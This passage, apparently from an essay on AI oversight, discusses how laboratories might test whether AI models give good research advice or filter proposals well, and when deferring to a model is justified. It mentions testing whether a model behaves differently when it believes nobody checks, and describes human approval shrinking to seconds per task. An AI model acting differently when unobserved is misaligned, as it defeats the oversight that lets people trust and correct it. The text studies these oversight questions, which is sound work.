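A model is useful as an adviser only if people decide better with it than without it, which its score alone can't show. A model that is worse than the experts may still help if it raises different points, as AI reviewers often do, and a more accurate one may do harm if its mistakes are persuasive. The best evidence would come from randomly giving some researchers the model's advice and comparing their decisions with those of the others. The study of the anger experiment gave a chatbot only to students, so similar trials with experts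 would be more informative.

A filter's mistakes are harder to notice because nobody sees the good proposals it rejects. Suppose a model reduces 1,000 proposals to 200, and experts read a random 60 of the 800 rejected ones and find none worth pursuing. About 5% of the rejected proposals, or 40, could still be good. To lower that figure to about 1%, the experts would have to read 300 and again find none. The laboratory would also need to repeat the check whenever it changed the model or the prompt, since a stricter prompt made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal. The check only works if the experts can recognise a good proposal, and their record with untried ideas gives some reason to doubt that they can.

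Letting a model make the final decision requires the least additional evidence when results arrive quickly. TasteVal directly supports letting a model choose the next experiment in a project with a fast and accurate score, because a bad choice will soon lower the score. Before deferring to a model on which alignment problems to fund, or whether a new system is safe, a laboratory would need support for every premise of the argument for deference. The model would need a good record on similar decisions, and the laboratory would need tests of whether the model behaves differently when it believes nobody will check, and some measure of how often its errors coincide with those of the other models and people involved.

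A laboratory can also give an AI the final say without meaning to. Carlsmith stresses that people may continue to supervise an AI that works at the level of top experts. But Clymer describes a researcher who must approve the work of agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, which leaves about three seconds per task in an eight-hour day. The AI is officially an assistant, but the researcher is no longer making the decisions, so the evidence about the AI's judgment should meet the standard for giving it the final say.

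For choices between experiments, laboratories could collect some of that evidence during ordinary work. They could record the model's choice and the researchers' choice before a project starts, then run both experiments in a random sample of the cases where the two differ. If the model's choice turned out better 60% of the time, they would need about 100 such cases to distinguish this from an even split. They could not test a judgment that a system is safe to release this way, because releasing an unsafe system might cause the harm that the judgment was supposed to prevent.
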